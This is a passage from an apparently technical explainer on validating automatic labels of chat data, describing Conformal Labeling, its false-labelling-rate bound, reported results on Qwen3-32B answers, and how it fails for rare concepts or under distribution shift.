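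The method requires accurate human labels and a corpus that is complete before the audit starts. Egami and colleagues developed it for analyses where the label is the outcome, such as whether a chat is harmful. It does not cover analyses that use the label to explain something else, such as how long a conversation lasts. *Large Language Model Hacking* also describes a variant called confidence-driven inference, which samples texts for people to read with unequal probabilities and adjusts the weight given to the automatic labels.

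### Accepting some individual labels

Someone who needs individual labels can accept the most reliable ones and send the rest to people or a stronger model. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for choosing which labels to accept, called Conformal Labeling. It limits the false labelling rate, the expected share of wrong labels among those accepted.

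1. People check the automatic labels of n randomly chosen items, called the calibration set, and find n₀ mistakes.
2. Every item gets an uncertainty score. For a probe, this could be 1 minus the probability it gives to its own label.
3. Each of the m unchecked items gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of the known mistakes that have lower uncertainty than the item. A small p-value means that the classifier is more certain about this label than about nearly all its known mistakes.
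4. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest j for which the following holds, where α is the target rate. It then accepts the first j labels.

p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ αj(n + 1) / (m(n₀ + 1))

The fraction (n₀ + 1) / (n + 1) estimates the share of labels that are wrong. Multiplying it by m and p₍ⱼ₎ gives an estimate of how many wrong labels have p-values at or below p₍ⱼ₎. The rule keeps this estimate at or below αj.

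Huang and colleagues tried this on multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B had answered with an error rate of 21.4%. With a target error rate of 10% among accepted answers, the method accepted 72.4% of the answers, and 10.0% of those were wrong on average. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can exceed it. With 1,000 calibration items, 48% of runs exceeded 10%, but 90% stayed below 11.4%. With only 10 calibration items, 90% of runs stayed below 21.4%.

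For a rare concept, the guarantee can hold without being useful. The probe in the million-chat example mislabels only about 1% of all chats, so with a target of 5% the method would accept every label, including the flags, 85% of which are wrong. Huang and colleagues also describe a version that controls the error rate separately within each group, which would solve this problem if the flagged chats were treated as a group. If scores are normally distributed as before, about 90% of the top 1,000 flags are right, so with a target of 10% the method would accept roughly those and leave the other 10,800 for people to check.

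The proof assumes that the calibration items and the unchecked items are independent draws from the same distribution. This makes them exchangeable, meaning that only chance determined which items people checked. A random sample from the corpus meets this condition, while a source set of contrast pairs does not.

Huang and colleagues tested a case where the assumption fails, calibrating on ordinary photographs and then labelling brightened ones. Accuracy fell from 73% to as low as 53%, but the false labelling rate rose only to about 11.7%, against a target of 10%. They describe the method as robust to moderate shift, but brightening is only one kind of change to images, and a text probe that relies on a spurious cue could fail much more severely. In the two-feature model, the probe would mislabel about one of 1,000 calibration texts from the source set. With a target of 5%, the method would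 therefore accept every label in the balanced corpus, and half of them would be wrong. If it were calibrated on a random sample of the balanced corpus instead, it would accept almost no labels, because the probe is nearly as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.
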